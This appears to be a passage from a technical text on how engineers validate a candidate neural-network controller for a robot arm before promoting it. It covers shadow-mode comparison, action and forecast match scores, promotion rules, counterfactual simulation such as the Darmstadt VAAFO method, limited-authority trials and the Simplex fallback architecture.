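
A shadow test meant to support promotion needs more preparation than the basic run described earlier. In this example, both controllers on arm B compute a command every 50 milliseconds.

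1. Engineers put the camera, the joint sensors and both controllers on one clock. If the candidate takes 40 ms longer than the script, the log can then still pair the two commands that came from the same image. The delay counts separately, as a fault of timing.
2. They install the state and action mappings and check them on recorded data. The log will keep the translated state and the network's original action as well as the final command.
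3. They cut the path from the candidate's computer to the motor drives. To test the cut, they send a small, obvious command from that computer, such as a slow turn of the wrist, while the arm is idle and nobody is near it.
4. Production starts, and a computer logs both commands, the command that the arm carried out, and whether the bracket ended up in the fixture.
5. Software converts both commands into a common quantity.
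6. It scores the difference between them, and the candidate's forecasts if it makes any.
7. Engineers watch the video of the worst mismatches and assign each a cause: a mapping error, a late image, a mistake by the candidate, a mistake by the script, or two acceptable ways of doing the same thing. They also watch a random sample of matches, because both controllers may have made the same mistake.
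8. They apply a promotion rule that they wrote down before the test began.

Step 5 is necessary because joint angles are a poor basis for comparison. A six-jointed arm can often reach the same gripper pose with its elbow up or down, so two commands that differ by 90° at one joint may put the gripper in the same place. The commands also differ in type, because the script sends waypoints while the candidate sends a target for the next step. Engineers can convert both into the gripper velocity each would produce over the next 50 ms.

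If engineers change the candidate after the review in step 7, for example by correcting the mapping, they have to restart the test because the earlier log is evidence about the old version.

### The previous action

Many policies take their own last action as an input, which helps them to move smoothly and to infer what the arm is doing:

$$a^C_t = \pi_C(o_t, a_{t-1}).$$

On arm A, $a_{t-1}$ was the action the arm had just carried out. In shadow mode, arm B does not carry out the candidate's commands, so engineers have to choose what to give the candidate as $a_{t-1}$.

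Suppose a bracket arrives late and the script holds the gripper still for two seconds, while the candidate commands a descent of 5 mm per step. If the candidate receives its own last command each time, the commands it receives over forty steps add up to 200 mm of descent, but the gripper in the images hasn't moved. The training data didn't include this combination, so the candidate's next commands mean little. It is normally better to give the candidate the command that the arm carried out, which here is no movement. Engineers first have to translate that command into arm A's terms, using the mapping $P$ from target commands to source actions.

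Giving the candidate the script's previous command as an input reveals part of the answer, because at twenty commands a second each command closely resembles the one before. A network that had only learned to repeat its previous action would repeat the script's, and would agree with the script almost all the time. Once in control, it would repeat its own mistakes. Engineers can check for this by scoring a trivial program that copies the script's last command. If the copier agrees with the script on 95% of steps and the candidate on 96%, the candidate's score is hardly evidence of skill. They can also rerun the candidate on the log with the previous action blanked out and measure how far agreement falls.

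Instead of receiving the last action directly, some networks keep an internal memory that they update at every step. Engineers can clear this memory at the start of each placement, but during the placement it will still record a history produced by the script.

### Action match

*Action match* is agreement, within a stated tolerance, between the candidate's command and the incumbent's at the same moment. Let $v^I_t$ and $v^C_t$ be the gripper velocities that the script and the candidate command at step $t$. Their difference is

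$$d_t = \lVert v^C_t - v^I_t \rVert,$$

and the match rate over $N$ steps with tolerance $\tau$ is

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,d_t \le \tau\,],$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the script commands $(0.10,\ 0,\ -0.02)$ metres a second, meaning forward and slightly down, and the candidate commands $(0.08,\ 0.01,\ -0.02)$. Then

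$$d_t = \sqrt{(-0.02)^2 + 0.01^2 + 0^2} \approx 0.022,$$

which is inside a tolerance of 0.03, so the step counts as a match.

The gripper also turns, and a turning speed can't be added to a velocity without a conversion. One solution is to multiply the difference in turning speed by the distance from the wrist to the far end of the bracket. If that distance is 0.1 m and the two commands differ by 0.2 radians a second, the velocity of the bracket's far end would differ by 0.02 m/s. Combining this with the 0.022 m/s above, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives about 0.03 m/s, which is right at the limit. Opening and closing the gripper needs its own score, such as the time between the two commands to open.

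The case for action match depends on an assumption about the arm: from the same state, similar commands lead to similar results. With $T_B(y, u)$ again standing for arm B's next state, this means

$$\lVert T_B(y, a^C_t) - T_B(y, a^I_t) \rVert \le \lambda\, \lVert a^C_t - a^I_t \rVert$$

for some moderate number $\lambda$. In free air the assumption is sound. A difference of 0.022 m/s over 50 ms puts the gripper 1.1 mm away from where the script would have put it. At the fixture the assumption can fail, because 1 mm may determine whether the bracket drops in or catches on the rim. The tolerance should therefore be much tighter near contact.

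Small differences can also add up, as in the earlier example of twenty 1 mm offsets, and every one of those steps would count as a match. To detect such a bias, engineers can add up the differences with their directions over a placement:

$$D = \Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} (v^C_t - v^I_t)\,\Delta t \Big\rVert,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the 50 ms between commands. $D$ is not the state deviation, since a candidate in control might have corrected itself. But differences that come from random noise mostly cancel in this sum, while a mapping that shifts every target to the left produces a large total.

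The match rate also depends on which steps engineers count, and they should leave out idle ones. Both controllers command no movement while arm B waits for brackets, so they match on every idle step. If the arm spends half its time waiting, a candidate that matches on only 80% of the moving steps scores 90% overall.

### Forecast match

*Forecast match* is agreement between what the candidate's model predicts will follow the incumbent's command and what then happens. Let $z_t$ be a measured quantity, such as the position of the bracket, and let $\hat T_C$ be the candidate's model. The model receives the observation at step $t$ and the script's next $h$ commands, and predicts

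$$\hat z_{t+h} = \hat T_C(o_t,\ a^I_t, \dots, a^I_{t+h-1}).$$

The forecast error is

$$f_t = \lVert \hat z_{t+h} - z_{t+h} \rVert,$$

and a forecast matches if $f_t$ is below a chosen limit. The script's later commands aren't known at step $t$, so a computer calculates longer forecasts afterwards from the log. It must give the model no image from after step $t$.

Suppose each of the two commands from the previous example lasts ten steps, or half a second. The script lowers the gripper at 0.02 m/s from 30 mm above the fixture. The model predicts a height of 20 mm and the camera measures 20.4 mm, so the error is 0.4 mm. For the candidate's command, the same model predicts that the gripper would have moved 5 mm to one side. No measurement can confirm or refute this, because the gripper never carried out that command. However long the test runs, engineers can check only the model's forecasts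 about the script's commands.

If the two commands are close, a forecast that is accurate for one will probably be accurate for the other. But the commands may be far apart on badly turned brackets, where the company most needs to know what the candidate's command would do.

Forecast match still has an advantage over action match. A candidate that handles a turned bracket differently from the script scores lower on action match, even if its way is better. This difference doesn't lower its forecast match as long as it correctly predicts the result of the script's attempt, including that the bracket will jam. A run of correctly predicted jams would be some evidence that the candidate's model represents the problem, but it wouldn't show that the candidate chooses a better command.

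The placing network turns observations into movements and has no predictive model. The company could train a separate model and attach it, but the forecast score would then measure the added model, and the placing network could choose bad commands without lowering the score. Forecast match is more informative for a candidate that uses its predictive model to select its actions.

Forecasts also need a baseline, because most of them are easy. In free air the gripper nearly always reaches its commanded position, so a program that predicts exactly that will have small errors too. If $b_t$ is the error of this simple program, the model's skill is

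$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_t f_t^2}{\sum_t b_t^2}.$$

A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than the simple program scores 0. Engineers should calculate $S$ separately for the steps near the fixture, where the simple program goes wrong.

### Writing a promotion rule

An average can conceal the one error that matters. Suppose a placement takes 100 steps, and on 99 of them the commands differ by only 0.005 m/s. At the remaining step the bracket touches the fixture. The script stops, but the candidate, which has no force reading on arm B, commands a further descent at 0.12 m/s. The average difference is

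$$\frac{99 \times 0.005 + 0.12}{100} \approx 0.006 \text{ m/s},$$

a fifth of the tolerance, and the match rate is 99%. Yet the candidate's command would have pushed the bracket 6 mm into a solid fixture within one step. The log contains only one such error because the script then opens the gripper, and the candidate, receiving an image of an open gripper, agrees that the arm should rise. In control, it might have kept pushing.

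A better rule limits the average, the worst error and the error in critical phases. Let $K$ be the set of steps within 10 mm of the fixture or within half a second of the gripper opening or closing. For arm B, the company might require all of the following:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} d_t \le 0.01, \qquad \max_{t} d_t \le 0.06, \qquad \max_{t \in K} d_t \le 0.01 \quad \text{(m/s)}.$$

It could also require that $D$ stay below 5 mm in each placement and that the two commands to open the gripper come within 50 ms of each other. The candidate in the example passes the first condition easily and fails the next two. The numbers are invented, and real ones should come from the task. For example, if the fixture accepts a bracket up to 0.5 mm off centre, a difference of 0.01 m/s uses up that margin in a single step.

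A limit on the worst error becomes harder to meet as the test gets longer. Five days of production yield 14,400 placements, or 1.44 million comparisons at 100 steps per placement, and one corrupted camera frame could break the limit. Engineers who can choose when to stop will be tempted to stop early, so they should fix the length in advance. They might also let a breach suspend promotion until somebody has found its cause, rather than end the test at once. A corrupted frame doesn't by itself excuse a breach, though, since the candidate will receive corrupted frames in service too.

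Agreement on ordinary brackets is also weak evidence about unusual ones, so a rule needs some requirement of coverage. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) describes such a rule for a controller that allocates computing effort during another model's training and doesn't run a robot. The controller starts in shadow mode while a simpler procedure makes the decisions. It takes over once it has observed a minimum number of decision points, has observed the results of all nine possible actions at least once, and has made predictions that beat a chance-adjusted threshold at several decision points in a row. Requiring consecutive successes guards against a lucky streak better than requiring a single good average.

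To meet the requirement on actions, the procedure in charge occasionally tries actions it has rarely used. This does little harm when a poor choice only wastes some computation. On arm B, however, the script would have to try unfamiliar movements on real brackets, which brings back the physical risk that shadow mode was supposed to avoid. The company can still require coverage of situations, for example at least 200 brackets in each 10° band of rotation, but it can't require that the arm has carried out every kind of movement the candidate might command.

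### Shadow mode as one gate among six

Someone who accepts matching as evidence doesn't have to hand over the whole station at once. The deployment order that Bista recommends, outlined earlier, has six stages in its full form, with shadow mode fourth:

1. offline evaluation on scenarios kept out of training;
2. stress tests in a simulator;
3. replay in a digital twin;
4. shadow mode beside the controller in use;
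5. a limited canary release with guardrails;
6. full deployment, once engineers have tested monitoring and rollback, meaning the return to the old controller.

A candidate that passes the shadow stage moves only to the canary release. On arm B, it might handle one bracket in fifty at reduced speed, with the script ready to take over. This makes it easier to defend promoting a skill once it matches the script, because the match has to justify only a small, supervised risk rather than weeks of unsupervised work.

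Bista also scores the shadow stage differently. In his sample code, a safety model $\hat c$ predicts the cost of each controller's action, and the program logs the difference:

$$\Delta_t = \hat c(o_t, a^C_t) - \hat c(o_t, a^I_t).$$

A candidate's actions can differ from the incumbent's by any amount, provided their predicted cost is no higher. That would suit the company, which wants different behavior on turned brackets. But the candidate's predicted cost is for an action that was never carried out, so it can't be checked against the log. If the safety model treats every slow movement as safe, it will assign a low cost to a candidate that slowly crushes brackets against the fixture.

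His example gate, for a system that routes network traffic and steers a drone, requires predicted risk to stay below a threshold for 48 hours of replay before the canary release. The right period for a robot arm would depend on how often difficult brackets arrive. Elsewhere, his example of a testable claim is that a new policy passes shadow validation with "no statistically significant increase in predicted risk". As a promotion rule, this would favor short tests, because with little data even a large increase may not be statistically significant. The company could instead require the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the average increase to lie below a margin chosen in advance. A short test gives a wide interval and fails, so the candidate has to stay in shadow mode until the estimate is precise enough.

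## The case for simulating what the silent skill would have caused

In the action-match example, the candidate's command differed from the script's by 0.022 metres a second, which was inside the tolerance of 0.03. Suppose the difference keeps that size and direction for five seconds. All 100 steps count as matches, but a gripper under the candidate's control could have ended up about 11 cm from where the script put it:

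$$0.022 \text{ m/s} \times 5 \text{ s} = 0.11 \text{ m}.$$

Well before then, the camera images would have shown the gripper beside the fixture instead of above it, and the candidate would have responded to them. Comparing commands can't account for that response, because each of the candidate's choices changes the situation it would have to respond to next.

The alternative is *counterfactual simulation*. It starts from a logged situation and estimates what would have happened if the candidate had been in control from then on. The simulated run begins in the script's real state, $\hat s_0 = s^I_0$, and continues as

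$$\hat o_t = \hat O(\hat s_t), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat T_B\big(\hat s_t,\ \pi_C(\hat o_t)\big).$$

Here $\hat O$ is a model of what arm B's camera and joint sensors would report, and $\hat T_B$ is a model of how the arm and the bracket move. The state deviation, estimated in this way, is

$$\delta_t = \lVert \hat s_t - s^I_t \rVert.$$

At 0.022 m/s, the candidate pushes the gripper 1.1 mm sideways in each 50 ms step. If it ignores the gripper's position, the offset reaches 110 mm after 100 steps. If it also moves the gripper back by a fifth of the offset whenever an image shows the gripper off course, the offset levels off at 5.5 mm, where the push and the correction are equal. A tester can't distinguish these two candidates using a shadow log, but can using a simulation, if its images are realistic enough for each candidate to respond as it would on the real arm.

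### The Darmstadt method

Researchers at Darmstadt developed Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO), a method that runs such simulations inside a moving car. Wachenfeld (2017), in *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving*, included it among ways to collect safety data, and Wang later worked it out in detail. VAAFO goes through the following steps.

1. A human driver or an older automated system drives the real car. A virtual car starts in the same place, at the same speed and with the same heading.
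2. The software under test receives real sensor data and drives the virtual car, which soon departs from the real one.
3. A computer recalculates where surrounding objects are from the virtual car's position.
4. After a set time, called its *lifetime*, the virtual car disappears.
5. New virtual cars start from the real car's current state at a regular interval, called the *birth cycle*.
6. When something notable happens, a trigger saves the recent data from a *ring buffer*, a memory of fixed size that overwrites its oldest contents.

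The third step is necessary because the sensors measure distances from the real car. Let $p_r$ and $p_v$ be the positions of the real and virtual cars on a map, and let $R_r$ and $R_v$ be rotations that stand for their headings. If the sensors detect an object at $q_r$ relative to the real car, its position relative to the virtual car is

$$q_v = R_v^{-1}\big(p_r + R_r\, q_r - p_v\big).$$

Suppose the real car's sensors detect a pedestrian 30 m ahead. The virtual car has braked and is now 4 m behind the real one, facing the same way, so the pedestrian is 34 m ahead of the virtual car.

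This works for a list of objects with known positions. But if a parked van hides a child from the real car, the list will omit the child even if the virtual car would have had a clear view. The list may also include objects that the virtual car's sensors would have missed. Arm B needs more than a list, because the placing network takes camera images as input. Engineers would have to render an image of the gripper in its new place.

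### How long a virtual copy should live

A longer lifetime gives consequences more time to develop, but simulation errors also have more time to build up. Suppose the model of arm B misplaces the gripper by up to 0.2 mm at each step, always in the same direction. The error can reach 4 mm after one second and 20 mm after five. An error of 20 mm is tolerable for detecting a deviation of 110 mm in free air. But the fixture accepts a bracket only if it is within 0.5 mm of centre, and the error could exceed that after three steps.

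The birth cycle determines how many copies run at once. With a lifetime of five seconds and a new copy every second, five copies of the candidate run at a time, and each needs its own images and its own share of computing power. A longer birth cycle needs less computation, but a brief dangerous moment may then fall too early or too late in a copy's lifetime for it to respond properly.

Starting a new copy also resets the state deviation to zero. If the candidate would have approached brackets from the side, a copy that starts once the script is already above the bracket will never make that approach. Short-lived copies therefore test the candidate only in states a few seconds away from those the script produces. Engineers could start some copies at the beginning of each placement and run them to the end, but the simulation errors would be larger.

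### Deciding which moments to keep

A car with several virtual copies produces far more data than anyone can review, so the triggers need some measure of danger. Wang's thesis bases them on a *criticality index*, a number that rises as a situation becomes more dangerous.

A simple measure of danger is how hard a car would have to brake to avoid a collision. If it is closing on a stationary object at 10 m/s from 20 m away, the braking it needs is

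$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 20} = 2.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

Suppose moving 2 m to one side would also avoid the object. The car has two seconds at its current speed, so it needs a sideways acceleration of only $2 \times 2 / 2^2 = 1$ m/s². A measure based only on braking would overstate the danger. On his research page, *Verification and validation*, Wang objects that existing measures either work only after the drive or cover only motion along the road. His group's measure uses acceleration and covers several evasive manoeuvres.

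On arm B, a trigger might save a case when a copy presses the bracket against the fixture with more than 10 N, releases it more than 0.5 mm off centre, or takes twice as long as the script. At 20 images a second, a ring buffer of 600 images would keep the 30 seconds before the trigger. Lowering the thresholds would save more of the cases that engineers need to see, but would also send them more harmless ones.

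### What the Darmstadt trials found

The published trials are small. Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, applied the method to two simulated cases and one real drive. They report that it could assess the automated car's safety during the drive and that the triggers found critical scenarios. This shows that the method can work, but three cases are too few to measure how many dangerous moments it misses or how often the virtual car crashes where a real one would not have.

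In a later paper, *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Wang, Storms and colleagues tested two kinds of system. The first was an algorithm that detects lane markings. They used a dataset to generate adversarial images, which are altered to make the algorithm fail, and their measures identified the difficult cases. State deviation hardly matters in a test like this, because a camera image is the same whatever the algorithm detects in it. On arm B, engineers could use the same kind of test, without simulation, for the part of the state mapping that locates the bracket.

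The second was a complete automated-driving system. In field experiments, pedestrians crossed a road in situations of varying danger while several virtual cars with different starting states ran at once. Wang and colleagues found that the different starting states widened the range of situations tested and exposed previously unknown unsafe scenarios, particularly ones prone to false positives, where the software detects objects that aren't there. A plausible reason is that a phantom object 60 m ahead may not matter to the real car but might make a virtual car that starts closer and faster brake hard.

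This variation partly makes up for copies otherwise starting where the incumbent is. On arm B, engineers could start one copy from the script's state, one with the gripper 5 mm to the left, and one with the bracket turned a further 10°. The second copy would directly test whether the candidate corrects an offset.

### Surroundings that do not react

The method's main weakness is that the people and objects around the virtual car respond to the real car. Suppose the virtual car brakes for a pedestrian and the real car doesn't. The driver behind has no reason to slow down, so the recorded car drives straight through the virtual one. The simulation records a rear-end collision that an attentive driver would probably have avoided.

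The opposite error is more dangerous. The virtual car might pull out in front of a cyclist who, in the recording, stopped to let the real car pass. The simulation would record no conflict, although a cyclist with no reason to stop would have been in the virtual car's path. A short lifetime limits both errors because the two cars have less time to separate. Replacing recorded road users with software models, as Weber and colleagues do, removes the fixed recordings but makes the result depend on how well the models imitate people.

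The same problem arises when a safety driver takes over during a road test, often before anyone knows whether the automation would have coped. Wachenfeld counts interventions due to danger separately from accidents and near misses, and requires engineers to analyse them afterwards because nobody knows how severe the outcome would have been. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a testing platform that combines real and virtual vehicles, supports this analysis by keeping the automation running in parallel after the takeover. Engineers then assess whether it would have handled the situation, so that they can correct unnecessary takeovers. But the safety driver's braking changes what everyone nearby does next, so the longer the parallel run lasts, the less the recorded traffic resembles the traffic the automation would have met.

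Even with an accurate model of traffic, the simulated machine differs from the real one. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), which describes how the driverless-taxi company Waymo tests its software, identifies differences in timing and sensor data. In the car, the software's modules run independently and don't wait for one another. The simulation doesn't run in real time, so it can miss a fault that appears only when one module is late. Adding the car's real computer to the simulation would reproduce the car's computing and networking more accurately, but would not make the simulated sensor data realistic.

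Shadow mode has neither gap, so the company could use it to check the candidate's timing and use simulation to test what its commands would cause.

### Views prepared in advance

Rendering a realistic image at every step for every copy is slow. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by preparing images before the test. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from camera images as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. The method uses the prepared images in two stages.

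In the first stage, a driving program receives a real recorded observation and plans the next four seconds. A simple overhead simulation carries out the plan without further input to the program, and scores it for collisions, progress, comfort and similar qualities. In the second stage, the program receives synthetic images of places where the car might be four seconds later and makes a new four-second plan from each, which the same simulation scores.

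The prepared places surround the point that the human driver reached. They are 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m on each side, and 5 m apart along the road, within the range the car could have reached by braking or accelerating. Since nobody yet knows where a given program would end up, the final score gives more weight to places near the end of its first plan. If $\hat x$ is that endpoint and $x^i$ is a prepared place with score $s_2^i$, then

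$$w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat x \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad s = s_1\, \frac{\sum_i w^i s_2^i}{\sum_i w^i},$$

where $s_1$ is the score from the first stage. With the default $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, and with positions in metres, a place half a metre from the endpoint has 29% of the weight of one exactly at it, and a place a metre away has less than 1%.

Because the weights are divided by their total, some prepared place always counts, however far away it is. If a program stops midway between two rows, every prepared place is at least 2.5 m away, yet the places in those two rows still account for almost all of the second-stage score. For arm B, the spacing would have to be small compared with the distance over which the right command changes. That distance might be a centimetre in free air but well under a millimetre at the fixture.

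Cao and colleagues compared the pseudo-simulation scores of 83 driving programs with their scores in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator based on recorded traffic. They used 244 real observations and 4,164 synthetic ones. The pseudo-simulation scores explained about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores ($R^2 = 0.8$), compared with about 70% for the first stage alone. Pseudo-simulation also needed only a sixth as many interactions with a simulated environment as nuPlan did. Average distance from the human driver's path, which does not account for consequences, had almost no correlation with the closed-loop scores.

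The second stage brings a fairly modest gain, measured against another simulation. The test therefore supports pseudo-simulation as a substitute for nuPlan that needs less computation, but not as a forecast of how the programs would do on a road. The 83 programs also ranged from ones that hold a constant motion to trained neural networks, and it is easier to tell a poor program from a good one than to choose between two good ones. The company will probably face the harder task, because it will be comparing a candidate with a script that already works on most brackets.

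Pseudo-simulation also only partly addresses the problem of surroundings that don't react. Other vehicles respond to the car under test using a rule-based driver model, but pedestrians and everything else repeat their recorded movements.

An arm has an advantage here because its camera can take real pictures of many of the alternative states. While the line is idle, engineers could have the script's motion controller hold the gripper at 125 points around its usual path, five along each axis, and take a picture at each. At five seconds a picture, this would take about ten and a half minutes. They could then give the candidate the pictures and check whether its commands lead back toward the fixture. This would replace $\hat O$ with the real camera for states before contact, without letting the candidate move anything. It would also measure the correction directly. In the earlier example, a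 picture taken 10 mm off course should produce a command that includes a 2 mm return.

The pictures would all show an arm at rest, however. A candidate that infers speed from successive images would need short recorded movements instead.

### Generated images and long runs

A reconstructed scene can be redrawn from a new angle, but it contains no information about how a bracket moves when the gripper pushes it. A *world model* can supply this information. It is a neural network that generates the next image from recent images and an action. The candidate computes its next action from the generated image, the model generates another image, and the loop continues until the bracket is in the fixture or on the floor. This requires no hand-written physics or geometric description of the station.

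The training data limits how well such a model can evaluate a skill. If the company trains one on arm B's logs, nearly all its examples will be successful placements by the script, so the model may generate a successful placement whatever the candidate commands. Engineers can test for this by giving the model a command with a deliberate 5 mm error at the fixture. If the generated bracket still drops in, the model's output doesn't reflect the command, and engineers can't rely on its success rate for the candidate. To fix this, they would need recordings of failures, including kinds that the script doesn't produce.

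A longer simulated run is not automatically a better test, either. Suppose the company has two programs for estimating how far the bracket has moved at each step. Program X is always 0.2 mm too high. Program Y is wrong by a random amount, typically 0.5 mm. On replayed data, with a fresh camera measurement before each estimate, X has the smaller error. Now engineers simulate 100 steps without giving either program any measurements. X's errors all point the same way and add up to 20 mm, while Y's partly cancel and come to about

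$$0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5 \text{ mm}.$$

The long run puts Y first. On arm B, the camera would correct both programs at every step, so the ranking from replay is the better guide to how they would perform in use. If the camera often lost sight of the bracket for seconds at a time, the long run would be more relevant. A simulation meant to support promotion should therefore supply measurements to the candidate as often as arm B will, with the same delays and gaps.

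### Contact, friction and moving objects

A driving simulation can usually stop when two objects touch, because the test has already failed. A placing skill has to make contact to succeed, so its simulation must also accurately predict what happens afterwards.

The simulation also can't rely on the recorded bracket once the script's gripper picks it up. While the bracket lies in the feeder, its position doesn't depend on either gripper, so engineers can recalculate it relative to the virtual gripper, as the Darmstadt method does with a pedestrian. After the pickup, the recorded bracket moves with the real gripper, so a virtual gripper that is half a second slower closes on nothing. The simulation has to leave a virtual bracket in the feeder and calculate its movements from then on, and no sensor on arm B can measure those movements.

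Small errors in friction can then reverse the outcome. Suppose the gripper releases the bracket with its edge on the fixture's rim, which slopes at 30°. With only gravity acting on it, the bracket slides in if the coefficient of friction is below

$$\tan 30^\circ \approx 0.58.$$

A simulation with a friction coefficient of 0.55 predicts a successful placement, but if the real coefficient is 0.60, the bracket stays on the rim. A film of oil could change the coefficient by more than that between two batches. Engineers can repeat each simulated placement with coefficients from 0.4 to 0.7. A candidate that succeeds throughout this range doesn't depend much on friction. If it succeeds only below 0.58, the result depends on a coefficient that nobody has measured.

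Engineers can partly check the simulation against the script's real failures. Suppose the script jammed on 120 of its last 5,000 brackets. When engineers simulate the script from the same starting states, the simulation reproduces 90 of those jams but adds 200 that never occurred. It misses a quarter of the real jams, and only 31% of its simulated jams are real, so a simulated jam would be weak evidence against the candidate. Engineers could adjust the simulated friction and fixture stiffness until the results agree better, then test the adjusted simulation on another week's brackets.

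Even a good result on that test would apply only to the way the script touches the fixture. If the candidate slides brackets in from the side, it will press on different surfaces, at different angles and speeds, and the script's placements contain no examples of that contact.

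## The case for judging a skill by trials in which it acts

On the third view of promotion, some faults appear only when commands reach the motors. Arm B's logs, for example, will not show the candidate sliding a bracket in from the side until the candidate moves the arm. On this view, the company should therefore give the candidate a little control early, keep the script ready to take over, and give the candidate more control as results come in.

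### Faults that need a moving arm

Suppose arm B responds to commands two steps (100 ms) later than arm A did, and the candidate corrects 70% of any sideways offset in the latest image. On arm A, an offset of 10 mm shrank to 3 mm after one step and 0.9 mm after two. On arm B, each correction arrives two steps late:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.7\,x_{t-2}.$$

If the gripper starts at rest 10 mm to the left, it is 13 mm to the right four steps after it begins to move and nearly 16 mm to the left five steps after that, and the swing keeps growing. With this delay, the swing would die out only if each correction were less than about 62% of the offset. The shadow log contains no such swing because the candidate's corrections never change its next image. A simulation would reproduce the swing, but only if somebody had measured the delay and included it.

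Motors also *saturate*, meaning they reach a limit and carry out only part of a command. The candidate might issue ten movements of 10 mm each, then an instruction to open the gripper. Arm B can move an empty gripper 12 mm per step, so these commands pass a check against its speed limit. When the gripper holds a heavy bracket, the arm moves it only 6 mm per step. After ten steps the gripper has travelled 60 mm, and it opens 40 mm short of the fixture.

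Contact force depends on the low-level controller, which acts roughly like a spring, pressing harder the further the gripper is from its commanded position. If arm A's controller pressed with 0.5 N per millimetre, the network may have learned to command a position 4 mm below the point of contact, which seated the bracket with 2 N. At arm B's 2 N per millimetre, the same command presses with 8 N and might bend the bracket. This fault could occur even if the state and action mappings translated every position perfectly.

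A bracket can also slip in the fingers. If each of two fingers presses with force $N$, the coefficient of friction is $\mu$, and the arm lifts a bracket of mass $m$ with upward acceleration $a$, the grip holds as long as

$$2\mu N \ge m(g + a).$$

With $\mu = 0.3$, $N = 10$ N and a bracket of 0.5 kg, the fingers can hold up to 6 N. The script lifts at 1 m/s², which takes 5.4 N. The candidate lifts at 3 m/s², which takes 6.4 N, so the bracket slides down between the fingers. No bracket slips in the shadow log, because the script lifted all of them.

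People adapt to the robot too. Perhaps the script pauses for two seconds after each placement, and the operator has learned to use the pause to clear scraps from the fixture. The candidate doesn't pause, but in shadow mode the operator's habit causes no trouble, and nobody can observe how the operator would respond to the candidate.

In real trials, success can depend heavily on a single moment of contact. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three policies that used two arms to flip a pancake and put it on a plate. The worst policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 runs, but then picked the pancake up in only 5 and completed the task in 4. The best completed 15 of 18. All three had learned from the same human demonstrations. The researchers did not also run the policies in shadow mode, so the results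 don't show whether comparing commands would have predicted the failures.

### Limited authority

In a first trial, engineers can limit how fast the candidate moves, how hard it presses, where it may go and which brackets it handles. Each limit reduces the possible damage but can also hide a fault.

| Limit | Example on arm B | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | At most 0.05 m/s, with gentle lifts | Brackets that slip during fast lifts |
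| Force | The low-level controller stops pressing at 5 N | Damage that the candidate would cause by pressing harder |
| Area | A box 100 mm wide above the fixture | Errors on the way from the feeder |
| Task | Only brackets within 10° of upright | Failures on turned brackets |

A candidate that passes under these limits can be given somewhat wider ones, but not full control. If the company doubles the permitted acceleration, it should treat the next fifty placements as a new test. The canary release in Bista's deployment order limits authority in another way, by giving the new controller only a small share of the work.

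A human operator can stop a candidate that is behaving strangely, but often can't react in time to prevent a collision. If the operator takes 0.7 seconds to notice a fault and press the stop button, a gripper moving at 0.05 m/s travels another 35 mm, so near the fixture it would stop too late. The force limit therefore has to work automatically. The operator is more useful for noticing slower problems, such as brackets that the candidate keeps placing slightly crooked.

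Engineers also have to decide what the arm does after a stop. It can freeze until somebody resets it, which is simple but halts production, or it can return control to the script.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers worked on ways to return control automatically to a trusted controller long before robots ran neural networks. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let factories upgrade software without stopping. They describe a factory that never adopted an improved process, although the process had worked in a pilot plant. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to change them had shut the process down. Their solution, Simplex, lets a new and possibly faulty controller run while a trusted one stands by.

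A common way to guard against faults is to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. Sha and colleagues point out that this leads to an "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the majority outvotes the upgraded ones. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Similarly, a rule that accepts the candidate's command only when it agrees with the script's prevents the candidate from ever doing better than the script on a turned bracket.

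Simplex therefore checks the state of the machine instead. Sha and colleagues divide states into three kinds:

- *operational* states, which the machine needs for its work;
- *mishap* states, in which it causes damage or injury;
- *hazardous* states, which are neither.

The safety margin is the distance between the operational states and the nearest mishap. The new controller's commands can be very different from the trusted one's, provided the machine stays within the agreed bounds.

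In a later account, Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, applies the check before each command. Engineers often can't prove that a complex controller's command is correct, but they can carry it out safely if they can establish that the resulting state will still be within the stability margin. For arm B, let $R$ be the set of states from which the script can still prevent a mishap. The rule is then

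$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^C_t & \text{if } \hat T_B(s_t, a^C_t) \in R,\\ a^I_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the script can slow the gripper at 1 m/s², and the mishap is hitting the fixture at speed. A gripper descending at $v$ needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, plus the distance it covers in the 50 ms before the next check. At 0.12 m/s that comes to

$$\frac{0.12^2}{2} + 0.12 \times 0.05 \approx 0.013 \text{ m},$$

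so the script has to take over at least 13 mm above the fixture. At 0.02 m/s the distance is only 1.2 mm. The candidate can get close to the fixture if it gets there slowly.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is complex and built for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range the secondary one can handle. In the 1990s the developers of Simplex also demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, where audience members inserted their own bugs, and on a semiconductor manufacturing process, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) describe in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

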